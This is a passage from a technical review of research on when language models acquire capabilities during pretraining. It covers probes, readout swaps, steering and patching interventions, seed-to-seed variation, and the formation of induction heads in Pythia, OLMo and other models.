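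He and colleagues therefore measure two things at each checkpoint. Availability is the accuracy of a probe on the hidden states. Native expression is the share of prompts on which the model's own readout scores the right word above the wrong one, for example "are" above "is". Guessing gives 50% on both.

Native expression is a more lenient test than naive prompting because it compares only the candidate answers and ignores every other word in the vocabulary. In one set of sentences with relative clauses, such as "The author that admires the senators", the fully trained Pythia-6.9B preferred the right verb form 75% of the time, but that verb was never its most probable next token.

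### A lead of one checkpoint

Among the tasks that a probe could not already do on an untrained model, agreement between subject and verb showed a clear gap at step 512:

| Model and task | Probe, untrained | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 | Own readout, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.9B, agreement with mixed nouns | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
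| 1B, simple agreement | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1B, agreement with mixed nouns | 53% | 98% | 48% | 93% | 97% |
| 1B, agreement with a relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

In the simple sentences, the second noun is always singular, so a probe could succeed by detecting any plural noun in the prompt. In the mixed sentences, the second noun can also be plural, and in about half of them its number differs from the subject's. The probe's 95% accuracy on the mixed sentences is therefore better evidence that the hidden state carries the number of the subject itself.

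The probe's lead over the model's output was short. For simple and mixed sentences, native expression had already risen by step 1,000, the next published checkpoint after step 512. Step 512 comes after about 1.1 billion tokens, or 0.4% of Pythia's pretraining, and step 1,000 after about 2.1 billion. The published checkpoints don't show when the output caught up within that interval. The lead is more substantial relative to earlier training, since the total number of tokens the model had seen nearly doubled between the two checkpoints. On "herself" and "himself", the probe and the output improved together.

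Encoding the subject's number in a hidden state is only part of the capability. The model must also connect plural subjects with "are" and singular ones with "is", and the probe learns this connection from its labels. At step 512, the model seems to have had the first part of the skill but not the second, which is closer to partial learning than to a finished capability that the right prompt would reveal. He and colleagues acknowledge that their gap shows when the model becomes able to express a choice between two words, not when an open-ended capability appears.

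### Reading early states with later readouts

If only the readout kept the model from giving the right answer, replacing it with a later checkpoint's readout should make that answer appear. He et al. tested this with readout swaps, which use one checkpoint's readout to score words from another checkpoint's hidden states. The method resembles Park's embedding patches but replaces the output end of the model.

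For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the hidden state in Pythia-1B at training step 1,000 gives "is" a higher score than "are" with the model's own readout from that step, but a lower score with the final readout. Over all 320 simple sentences, using the final readout raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. But rotating the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible lowered accuracy to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depends on how the final readout's directions are oriented relative to the early hidden states.

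At step 512, where the gap was largest, swapping in other readouts did not help. He and colleagues tried the readouts of all the intermediate checkpoints, and the best scored about 49% on the simple sentences, so none of them could use the information in the hidden state. The hidden states presumably had to change before any readout could express the subject's number, so a slow readout cannot fully explain the delay in agreement.

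Swaps did help with ordinary next-word prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss by 1.50 nats for Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states and by 0.15 for its step-512 states. These gains held up in the rotation test. But only 2.3% of the predicted tokens were English, while Pythia's training text was about 97% English. For English, the best readout lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the step-1,000 readout raised the loss of the step-256 states by 0.73 nats. From step 1,000 on, swaps barely helped with English.

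### When the readout takes shape

He and colleagues also tracked the readout itself, using only the models' published weights. Their method, parameter-trajectory crosscoding, learns a set of directions called features and rebuilds each token's row from a small number of them. All checkpoints share one numbered list of features, so the researchers could follow a feature as it grew, changed direction or faded. They combined six measures of change into one score and looked for the period when many kinds of change coincided.

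In three Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, this period ran from about step 512 to step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through pretraining. The peak stood out from chance alignment of the measures, and 20 of the 21 fitted sets of features gave the same period. OLMo-2-7B had a similar peak between 1% and 3% of the way through its main pretraining stage, but that peak did not stand out clearly from chance.

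The readout also came to reflect the meanings of words at about this time. The researchers trained probes on its rows to recognise 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, typical probe accuracy rose from 50% before the model was trained to 87% at the end of its training, and the probes could recognise all 35 categories by step 1,000. They beat controls based on word frequency, word length and shuffled labels.

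Output measured early in training therefore comes through a readout that is still forming. The abrupt improvement in in-context learning between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens comes soon after this period or overlaps with it. A slow readout is unlikely to explain the delays in chat-style arithmetic, multiple-choice exams and fine-tuning described earlier, because they mostly come hundreds of billions of tokens later, when each hidden state in Pythia works best with its own readout or a neighbouring one.

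### Features that form across checkpoints

Researchers have used similar crosscoders on hidden states to find out when a model starts to represent a concept. The crosscoders can detect features that appear, persist or disappear during pretraining, such as one for irregular plural subjects, and estimate when each feature begins to affect the model's performance on a task.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features begin to form around one point in pretraining, while more complex ones emerge later. They traced causal links between the features and performance on later tasks. They relate their findings to a two-stage account of training, in which a model learns the statistics of text first and then features.

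A feature's date is the date of a representation, though, and a capability may need several representations and a way to use them.

### Speeding up the readout

He and colleagues trained small models to test whether the readout's own learning speed controls the delay, which measurements on existing checkpoints cannot show. The models had 31 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens. All started from the same parameters and saw the same data in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate or four times the normal rate. In a fourth, the researchers halved the warmup, the opening period in which the learning rate rises to its full value.

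With a faster readout, the typical feature reached its peak strength earlier, at step 128 in the slow run, step 64 in the normal run and step 32 in the fast run. Halving the warmup did not change this timing. This matters because the warmup of the larger Pythia models ended at step 1,430, during the period when their readouts changed most.

The gap between availability and expression also closed sooner with a faster readout. For these small models, the researchers divided tokens into four classes by how common they are, and compared how well a probe and the model itself predicted the class of the next token. They did not test agreement or arithmetic. The slower the readout, the larger the gap at steps 256 and 512. It closed by step 1,024 in every run except the slow one, where it closed by step 2,048. After that the model did better than the probe, so the probe's accuracy understated how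 well the class could be predicted from the hidden states.

Early in training, after 0.27 billion tokens, the fast run's loss on unseen text was 1.20 nats lower than the normal run's. By the end, all four runs were within 0.06 nats of one another. Comparing two training methods by their early checkpoints could therefore favour the one with the faster readout, even if the finished models are equally good.

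This is the only experiment in the study that changes training itself, and it supports the idea that how fast the readout learns affects when information reaches the output. But the researchers trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the timing varies with the starting parameters. The readout also makes up about 42% of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger ones. Changing the readout during training also changes the hidden states, so the runs cannot isolate a fixed internal capability that only lacked a better readout.

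## Does changing a model's internal states make it succeed before prompting does?

An intervention changes one of a model's hidden states while the model is running, rather than only reading it as a probe does, and the model then finishes the answer itself. This is the closest counterpart in language models to the latent interventions that made the image generators produce small blue circles about 2,000 training steps before ordinary prompts did. If language models form hidden capabilities in the same way, interventions should start to work at earlier checkpoints than prompting does.

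Researchers mostly intervene by steering or patching. Steering adds a vector to a hidden state. The vector usually comes from a comparison, such as the difference between the hidden states for angry and happy text. Patching replaces a hidden state with one copied from the model's run on another prompt. Steering moves the state along one direction, while patching brings in everything the copied state contains, which may include the answer.

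### Recalling which item goes with which name

Ravulapalli and Chadha combined probes with steering across the training of Pythia models in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). Each prompt lists pairs of names and items, such as "Ben: paint", followed by filler text and an unfinished sentence like "The task for Ben is:". The pairs are randomized for every prompt, so the model has to find the answer in the prompt. The model's answer is whichever of 25 possible items it scores highest. With six pairs in the prompt, picking one of the listed items at random is correct 16.7% of the time.

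At each checkpoint, the researchers trained a probe to read the right item from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Whenever the probe's item differed from the model's, they steered the model with

h′ = h + 0.5 · ‖h‖ · u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, and u is a unit vector pointing from the model's item towards the probe's item. The push is therefore half as long as the hidden state. This step does not use the right answer, although the probe learned from labelled examples.

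In Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 1.9% of the model's errors early in pretraining and 66.8% at the end. In Pythia-6.9B the share rose from 15.8% to 51.1%. For comparison, the researchers also steered towards the known right answer and along a random vector of the same length. Their counts of corrected errors, which give slightly different shares, are:

| Model | Training step | Errors | Steering towards the right answer | Steering towards the probe's answer | Random vector |
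|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 (end) | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 (end) | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

By step 8,000, about 6% of the way through pretraining, steering the 1.4B model towards the right answer corrected 239 of 298 errors. This doesn't establish that a capability had formed early and stayed hidden, because the researchers supplied the right answer, and steering towards a wrong one might have worked just as well.

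The effect on answers that were already right suggests that it would have. At step 8,000, steering towards the probe's answer lowered the 1.4B model's accuracy over all 400 trials from 25.5% to 23.8%. If these are the same trials as in the table, the model went from 102 right answers to 95 even though steering corrected 56 errors, so steering must have spoiled 63 right answers. At the end of pretraining, steering raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%, and the same arithmetic gives only two spoiled answers.

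Steering moved the model toward the probe's answer at both checkpoints, but those answers were much more accurate by the end of pretraining. In a separate set of trials, the probe was right on 23% of the 1.4B model's errors at step 8,000 and on 83% at the end. If steering works on 80% of errors when the target is right, and the target is right 23% of the time, it should correct about 18% of them, close to the observed 19%. The same calculation for the end of pretraining gives 74%, somewhat above the observed 64%. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that they cannot separate the effect of better targets from that of greater sensitivity to steering, because they did not record which trials had a correct target. In the 6.9B model, both target accuracy and sensitivity seem to have changed.

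Steering towards the probe's answer therefore adds less to the probe result than it seems to. The information comes from the model's own hidden state, but the probe picks out the right item, which is the step the model failed at, and the steering vector carries that choice to the output.

The training trajectory also gives little evidence that the information was available before the model could use it. In a second implementation with separate analysis code, the probe's accuracy on Pythia-1.4B rose from 26.1% to 97.2% over pretraining, while the model's own accuracy reached 61.0%. At the last checkpoint, the probe found the right item on 95.3% of the trials that the model got wrong. But a planned test found no clear difference in when the two accuracies began to rise. The model's rise was estimated to begin after about 15% more training steps than the probe's, with an interval from 21% fewer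 to 63% more. The probe already beat guessing at the first checkpoint, so its accuracy may have begun to rise earlier. The gap between the two accuracies clearly grew during training.

### Wrong choices whose scores still hold the answer

Even if a probe finds the right answer every time a model gets it wrong, the right answer may still have reached the output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which a model chooses between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Its hidden state records the right answer perfectly. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model therefore always picks A, but the right answer can be read from B's score.

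| Right answer | Score for A | Score for B | Model's choice | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | A | A |
| B | 0 | −1 | A | B |

The model always chooses A, so it is wrong half the time, and the probe gives the right answer in all of those cases. But the two scores also show which answer is right, because B's score is −1 when B is right and −2 when A is. Adding 1.5 to B's score would therefore make every choice correct without changing any hidden state. The scores contain all the information in the hidden state, and it is lost only when the model picks the answer with the highest score.

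In a real model, the scores may contain less information about the answer than the hidden state does. A researcher can test this by training one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the scores, then comparing them on the same errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for Pythia-1.4B, using different wording for training and testing. They compared the decoders by log loss, which is lower when a decoder assigns more probability to the right item.

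On the 193 errors at the end of pretraining, the decoder trained on scores had a loss 0.007 lower than the decoder trained on the hidden state (95% interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher), so the comparison detected no advantage for the hidden state. At step 1,000, the decoder trained on scores had a much lower loss.

This null result is weak evidence that the hidden states and the scores contain the same information. At the end of pretraining, the decoder trained on hidden states named the right item on 14.0% of errors and the one trained on scores on 18.1%, both close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six listed items. The decoders had only 20 training examples per item and were tested on new wording. Decoders this inaccurate could easily miss a difference. Still, the result leaves the large gap between the probes and the model's choices without a clear explanation. One cause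 could be that the right item scores fairly high but not quite highest. It ranked second on 12 of 232 errors at step 1,000 and on 43 of 193 at the end.

Outsiders cannot yet check much of this because the public release lacks the saved files behind the steering counts and the script that produced them. The paper also reports a similar rise in probe accuracy in OLMo-2 models, but the code for those probes is missing, so outsiders cannot check how the researchers chose the layer or built the trials. The OLMo-2 results therefore add little to the Pythia ones.

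### Steering towards an emotion

Researchers who steered an image model towards blue had already asked it for a blue circle, so the vector repeated part of the prompt. But steering a language model towards the answer to a question adds something the prompt left out. Asking a language model to write angrily and then steering it towards anger is a closer parallel, because the vector again repeats part of the prompt.

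In *Linear Steerability in Language Models* (2025), She, Li and colleagues tried this on checkpoints of CrystalCoder, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. To build a vector for anger, they paired short scenarios, such as someone jumping a queue without apologising and a friend paying an unexpected compliment. They took the difference between the hidden states for each pair and found the direction along which these differences varied the most. They added this direction, multiplied by 40, to the top ten layers while the model wrote a reply, and had ChatGPT rate how angry the reply was.

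Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, after which the ratings rose sharply. The model could already express anger in response to prompts before then, so prompting worked before steering did, the reverse of the order in the image generators. Fear, like anger, became steerable relatively early, whereas sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and were still hard to steer at the end of pretraining.

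Steering towards correct answers gave a similar result. She and colleagues built vectors from the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, and tested them on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Every question in a set got the same vector, so the vector could not contain the answer to any particular question. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it later. On the two sets of science questions from the ARC benchmark, it helped only at the last checkpoint. But on the harder set, the unsteered model with 25 worked examples in its prompt already scored 38% when it was 7% of the way through pretraining, compared with about 25% for guessing.

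She and colleagues conclude that a model can represent a concept well before steering can make the model express it. Their main evidence for the early representation is that prompts could already bring out the emotion. Their direct measure of how well the hidden states line up with the anger vector was close to noise before 48% of pretraining and high only after 68%, about when steering started to work. So early in pretraining, either the model did not yet represent anger along a single direction, or the method had not found that direction.

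Several features of the experiment make the date of 68% uncertain:

- She and colleagues briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogue before testing it. Otherwise the checkpoints could not hold a conversation, and one answered an insult with news of a band's latest album.
- ChatGPT rated each reply against one from the fully fine-tuned final model under steering, which counted as a 10. An early model that was angry in a different way may have scored too low.
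- They used the same strength at every checkpoint, so they could not tell whether stronger steering would have moved the onset earlier.

Neither study supports the prediction that interventions succeed before prompting does. In CrystalCoder, prompting worked before steering. In Pythia-1.4B, steering towards the probe's answer still slightly hurt performance at step 8,000, when the unsteered model was already doing better than chance.

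The two studies also suggest that models become more responsive to steering during training. In Pythia-1.4B, steering towards the right answer corrected 3% of errors at step 1,000 and 80% at step 8,000, while the probe was right on about 23% of errors at both steps. A failed intervention at an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, which may form before steering starts to work.

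### Patching written reasoning into a direct answer

Writing out the steps helps models so much with word problems that the hidden states from a written solution may contain something a direct answer lacks. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K step by step, and saved the hidden states for every token the models generated. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to give only the answer, replaced the hidden state at the end of this prompt with one of the saved states from the same layer, and let the model generate text as usual.

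Without a patch, Llama answered 8.7% of the problems correctly and Qwen answered 19.8%. With patches, the researchers found at least one hidden state that led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. These included nearly all the problems for which the written solution had ended in a wrong answer.

The 99% figures resemble a pass@k score with a very large k, because a problem counts as solved if any of some 2,700 attempts matches the answer key. A written solution in Llama has about 170 tokens, and the researchers patched from about half of its 32 layers, which gives that number of attempts. When they replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still gave the right answer. Part of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the model, which may be enough to make it ignore the instruction to skip the working. It would be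 fairer to compare the 99% figures with the share of problems for which at least one of 2,700 random vectors gives the right answer.

Whether a patch gives the model the answer seems to depend on which part of the written solution it comes from. Patches from the first quarter of the solution worked more often than those from the last quarter (34% against 22% for Llama), even though the model had usually not reached the answer in the first quarter. Patching from the best single position and layer in the first quarter solved 80% of the problems when the model could write a long reply, but patches from the last quarter did best when it could write fewer than 25 tokens.

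The early patches probably make the model start writing out its working. Replies with full working were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for replies that gave only an answer. Patching a single early position also solves 80% of problems, close to the 84.6% that Llama gets when the prompt asks for steps. So these patches bring out a capability that a better prompt also brings out. The late patches are more likely to contain the answer or something near it, in which case their success doesn't show whether the model could have found the answer on its own.

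In their follow-up on 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas replaced the search over patches with one steering direction per question. They averaged the successful states, meaning those whose patch gave the right answer, and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. They then turned the final hidden state of the direct prompt to point that way. For comparison, they averaged these directions over all the questions in a task and used the result for every question. Llama's scores, in percent, include:

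| Task | Direct answer | Written steps | The question's own direction | One direction for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 tasks | 46 | 69 | 85 | 46 |
| GSM8K | 9 | 85 | 86 | 32 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0 | 66 | 82 | 48 |
| Boolean expressions | 58 | 84 | 100 | 54 |
| Causal judgement (yes or no) | 53 | 59 | 83 | 55 |

A direction built from a question's own successful states beats written reasoning on average, with about a tenth as many tokens. But building it requires the answer key for that question. If the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", the successful states are those that make the model answer "yes", so a direction built from them points towards "yes" whether or not the model could work out the answer. The perfect score on Boolean expressions, with replies of about three tokens, fits this explanation.

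The direction that a whole task shares cannot carry individual answers in this way, and it left the average score unchanged. For both Llama and Qwen, it raised scores by more than ten points only on GSM8K and multistep arithmetic. Writing out the steps helps greatly on these tasks, so the shared direction probably prompts the model to show some working. Accuracy also did not improve when the researchers trained a separate predictor to guess each question's direction from the direct prompt alone.

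### When an intervention is a fair test

An intervention reveals a capability only if it does not supply the answer. It may change how the model approaches a task or strengthen a request already in the prompt, but the model must produce whatever part of the answer changes from question to question.

It is often easy to calculate the most information an intervention could supply. Choosing the right one of six items takes about 2.6 bits, so steering Pythia-1.4B towards the right answer on all 298 errors at step 8,000 supplied up to 770 bits, which is all the information needed to answer those questions. If researchers instead used a single vector for the whole task and chose its layer and strength from 80 combinations, that choice would add only about six bits. They should also build the vector from questions outside the test, so that the vector itself doesn't supply the answers.

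A second check is to steer towards a wrong answer. If the model follows that push as readily as a push towards the right answer, the vector is determining the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this check on models asked to give the final value of a variable in real Python programs. In all 18 of their experiments with synthetic prompts, steering towards the wrong content had done harm, but with real programs it corrected some errors in every model. In one model, steering towards the probe's answer corrected 49% of errors and steering towards wrong content corrected 33%, so only the 16-point difference could reflect what the probe had read.

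Researchers should also report accuracy on all questions, since a strong intervention can correct some answers while making others wrong. They should test a random vector with as many attempts as the real one.

The direction that all GSM8K questions shared comes closest to passing these checks, but Mehrafarin and Konstas built it from the same questions they tested it on, and they tested only finished models. Rebuilding such a direction at successive checkpoints, from a separate set of problems, would show whether it starts to work before a prompt that asks for written steps does.

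## Do capabilities form suddenly, and at the same point in every training run?

Comparing interventions with prompts takes only one training run, but Park and colleagues also hypothesize that hidden capabilities appear suddenly and consistently across runs. In line with this, interventions started to work at about the same step in each of their five image-model runs. Testing the hypothesis on a language model requires training it several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its starting parameters and the order of its training data. This is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models, and nearly all of it concerns capabilities that ordinary prompts reveal.

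### Same size, different outcomes

Models of the same size with the same training can differ in whether they form a capability. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. One-layer models added shorter numbers perfectly but never managed the longer sums, however wide they were.

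Above a minimum size, the chance of success rose gradually with model size, which can look like a sudden jump if researchers train only one model per size. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a typical run fails at the smaller size and succeeds at the larger one, although the chance of success has risen by only 20 percentage points.

Counting a 40-digit sum as right only if every digit is right could create such a split by itself. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a score that can change by small amounts. For each sum, they calculated the model's loss on every token of the answer, given the correct tokens before it, and kept only the largest. They then averaged these largest losses over the test set:

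error = average over sums of max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th token of the answer. The largest loss is on the digit the model is least likely to get right, and one wrong digit makes the sum wrong. Suppose an answer has 40 digits, and the model gives the correct digit a probability of 99% in 39 positions and 1% in the other. Its average loss is only about 0.12, but its largest loss is 4.6. If further training raises the 1% to 10%, the largest loss falls to 2.3, so the score reflects the progress even though the answer is still wrong.

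The runs still fell into two groups under this score, so all-or-nothing marking did not create the groups. This isn't quite conclusive, because a continuous score can also bunch runs together. For example, a model that assigns the correct digit a probability of 99% and one that assigns it 99.99% both have a loss close to zero.

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took the finished Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and its readout with random numbers, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times with different random numbers. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero while others reached at least 25%, the guessing level. Above 20%, all 80 scored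 around 25% or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test confirmed it.

This split probably has more to do with expressing knowledge than with having it. All 80 runs inherited the same lower layers, which held much of what Qwen had learned in pretraining. The runs differed mainly in whether they relearned to answer multiple-choice questions. That fits the idea that expression depends on chance, but it doesn't show that the knowledge first formed at a predictable point in training.

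A run can also fail because the model learned a different rule. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other relies on word order. Most six-layer models learned the English rule and scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the other.

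### Sudden gains and attention patterns

Zhao and colleagues looked at the end of training, so their results don't show when each run learned its task. Researchers need many checkpoints from many runs to see that. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides them for five small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. It adds nine new training runs to the original for each model, making ten per size. The runs differ in both starting parameters and data order, so either could explain differences between them.

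*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* measures when simple skills first appear in ten training runs at each of these sizes. In one test, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model must predict the missing token. The skill counts as learned at the first checkpoint where the right token is the model's top choice. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely among runs of the same size.

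The probability of the right token stayed very low until the onset, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. Checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the rise could have taken up to 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of training. That is sudden compared with the whole run, but the learning could still have been gradual between checkpoints.

The researchers attributed the jumps to attention. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and passes on information from each in proportion to its weight. These weights form the head's attention pattern. For the copying task, one head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy.

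To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that succeeded and recorded the patterns. They then substituted them into the previous checkpoint, which had failed. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints in the probability of the right answer.

This resembles the experiment in which Park and colleagues copied an embedding module from late in training into an image generator from early in training. But the embedding module only translates the request, whereas an attention pattern that points to the token to be copied comes close to giving the answer. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by how much each raised the probability of the right token on the same prompt. The result is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint could already use the information once its attention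 was directed to the right token, but weak evidence that it had the whole capability.

Within a single run, the onset of copying varied between prompts for the same task. The researchers suggest that a model may learn the copying method all at once but learn when to apply it at different times for different prompts. If so, the method would briefly be a hidden capability. In the 410-million-parameter models, different prompts shared on average 23% of the heads they relied on, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random. The figure was 46% in one run and only 7% in another. This overlap is consistent with a common method, but most of the heads were not common to all the prompts.

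Attention patterns may be slow to form because the model has to find a few relevant tokens among many. In a synthetic task from the same study, each of 16 output bits depended on three particular input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the attention heads found the right inputs for another output bit. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right inputs, the flat stretches disappeared. However, a model's output can improve suddenly while its internals change gradually, as the steady movement of attention in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* showed.

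### Regular averages, irregular answers

Average performance varies much less across the PolyPythias runs than the point at which a single skill appears. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of every size started giving non-random answers around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Final scores on four benchmarks were similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training.

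Individual answers were less consistent across runs. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option about 63% of the time. Two runs can therefore have the same score while getting different questions right.

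Averaging helps explain why benchmark curves are similar across runs even though individual capabilities form at irregular times. If each run learns to answer each of a thousand questions at a random time, the differences average out, and every run has nearly the same curve. Similar benchmark curves are therefore weak evidence that any particular capability forms at the same point in every run.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that several abilities developed after about the same number of training tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. But the original Pythia suite has only one run per size, so we can't tell from it how much the timing varies by chance. The ten-run study found that larger models usually learned earlier.

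### A similar order, up to a point

Models might learn skills in the same order even if they learn them at different points in training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* on models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital, and 38 that combine simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested each model at about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training or less, and counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80%.

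The models learned copying first, then, in roughly this order, changing letter case, changing word forms and translating. They learned multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning late. The rank correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs, where 1 means exactly the same order and about 0 means unrelated orders. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and was high even between model families trained on different data.

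Liu and colleagues gave all the tasks that a model never learned the same date, after the end of the period they examined, which could inflate this figure. Suppose two models fail the same 45 of 90 tasks and learn the other 45 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.86, because they agree on which tasks come last. In the study, tasks that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout, so part of the agreement probably reflects which tasks are hard for every model.

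The result also depends on using a fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead dated each skill to the checkpoint where the model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and the lowest was 0.09. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but it means the regularity applies to when skills become reliable, not when they start to improve.

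The parts of a skill also didn't always appear before the whole. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either component, but in 19 it appeared before one of them and in three before both. Those three cases all involved giving the first letter of a phrase, which may have been hard for the models for reasons unrelated to the combined tasks. The checkpoints were also tens of billions of tokens apart, so they can't show the order of skills that appeared between the same two checkpoints.

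### When induction heads form

Induction heads are the best evidence that a capability can form at a predictable point in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that an induction head continues a repeated sequence. After A, B, …, A, it predicts B. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Maria Okonkwo" and the latest word is "Maria", the head makes "Okonkwo" more probable.

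The standard mechanism takes two steps, in different layers. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Okonkwo" now holds the information that "Maria" preceded it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Maria" finds the position with that record and copies its token, "Okonkwo". *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that in practice several heads of each kind may work together.

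Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how strongly heads do this by giving models a random sequence twice. The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. They trained models with different settings and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which this score begins to rise:

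N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

B is the batch size, the number of sequences the model processes before each update, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. When the batch size doubles, the onset comes after about 1.5 times as many tokens but fewer updates. The predicted and observed onsets had a correlation of 0.986 for models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. When the researchers repeated six settings with three seeds, the onset varied little.

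For Pythia, which was trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 0.8 billion tokens. Published checkpoints have no induction heads at 1.07 billion tokens and strong ones at 2.1 billion, so the prediction is too early by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. When induction heads form is thus fairly predictable, but it depends on the training setup as well as the capability. With sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, they did not form during the billion tokens of training.

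In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the model's accuracy at copying rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score. At least part of this lag arises because accuracy is a coarser measure, which counts a success only when the right token ranks first. The token's average rank improved at about the same time as the prefix-matching score.

The set of heads that do the copying is less stable than the time at which they form. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found that induction and previous-token heads appeared within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The induction heads found early on included two-thirds of the final ones, but of all the heads in the two sets, only about a third were in both. For example, if 20 early heads and 12 final heads shared eight, those eight would be two-thirds of the final set but a third of the 24 heads overall.

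Xu also tracked heads that mostly attend to the first token of a text. The share of such heads grew gradually in Pythia 1B and OLMoE, but in OLMo 1B it rose from 7% to 70% between two successive checkpoints in the scan, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. The same internal change can therefore look sudden in one model and gradual in another, and widely spaced checkpoints exaggerate the difference.

### Why an early part is not a hidden whole

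If copying needs a previous-token head, that head should form first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, checked this in seven published training runs from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families. He gave each model random sequences twice and measured how much better it predicted them the second time. A model counted as able to copy once this gain reached 2 nats, and as having a previous-token head once its previous-token score reached 0.10.

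| Model family | Checkpoint (tokens) | Previous-token score | Copying gain (nats) | Copying passes 2 nats at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

The order was the same in all three families, although widely spaced checkpoints make the length of the lead uncertain.

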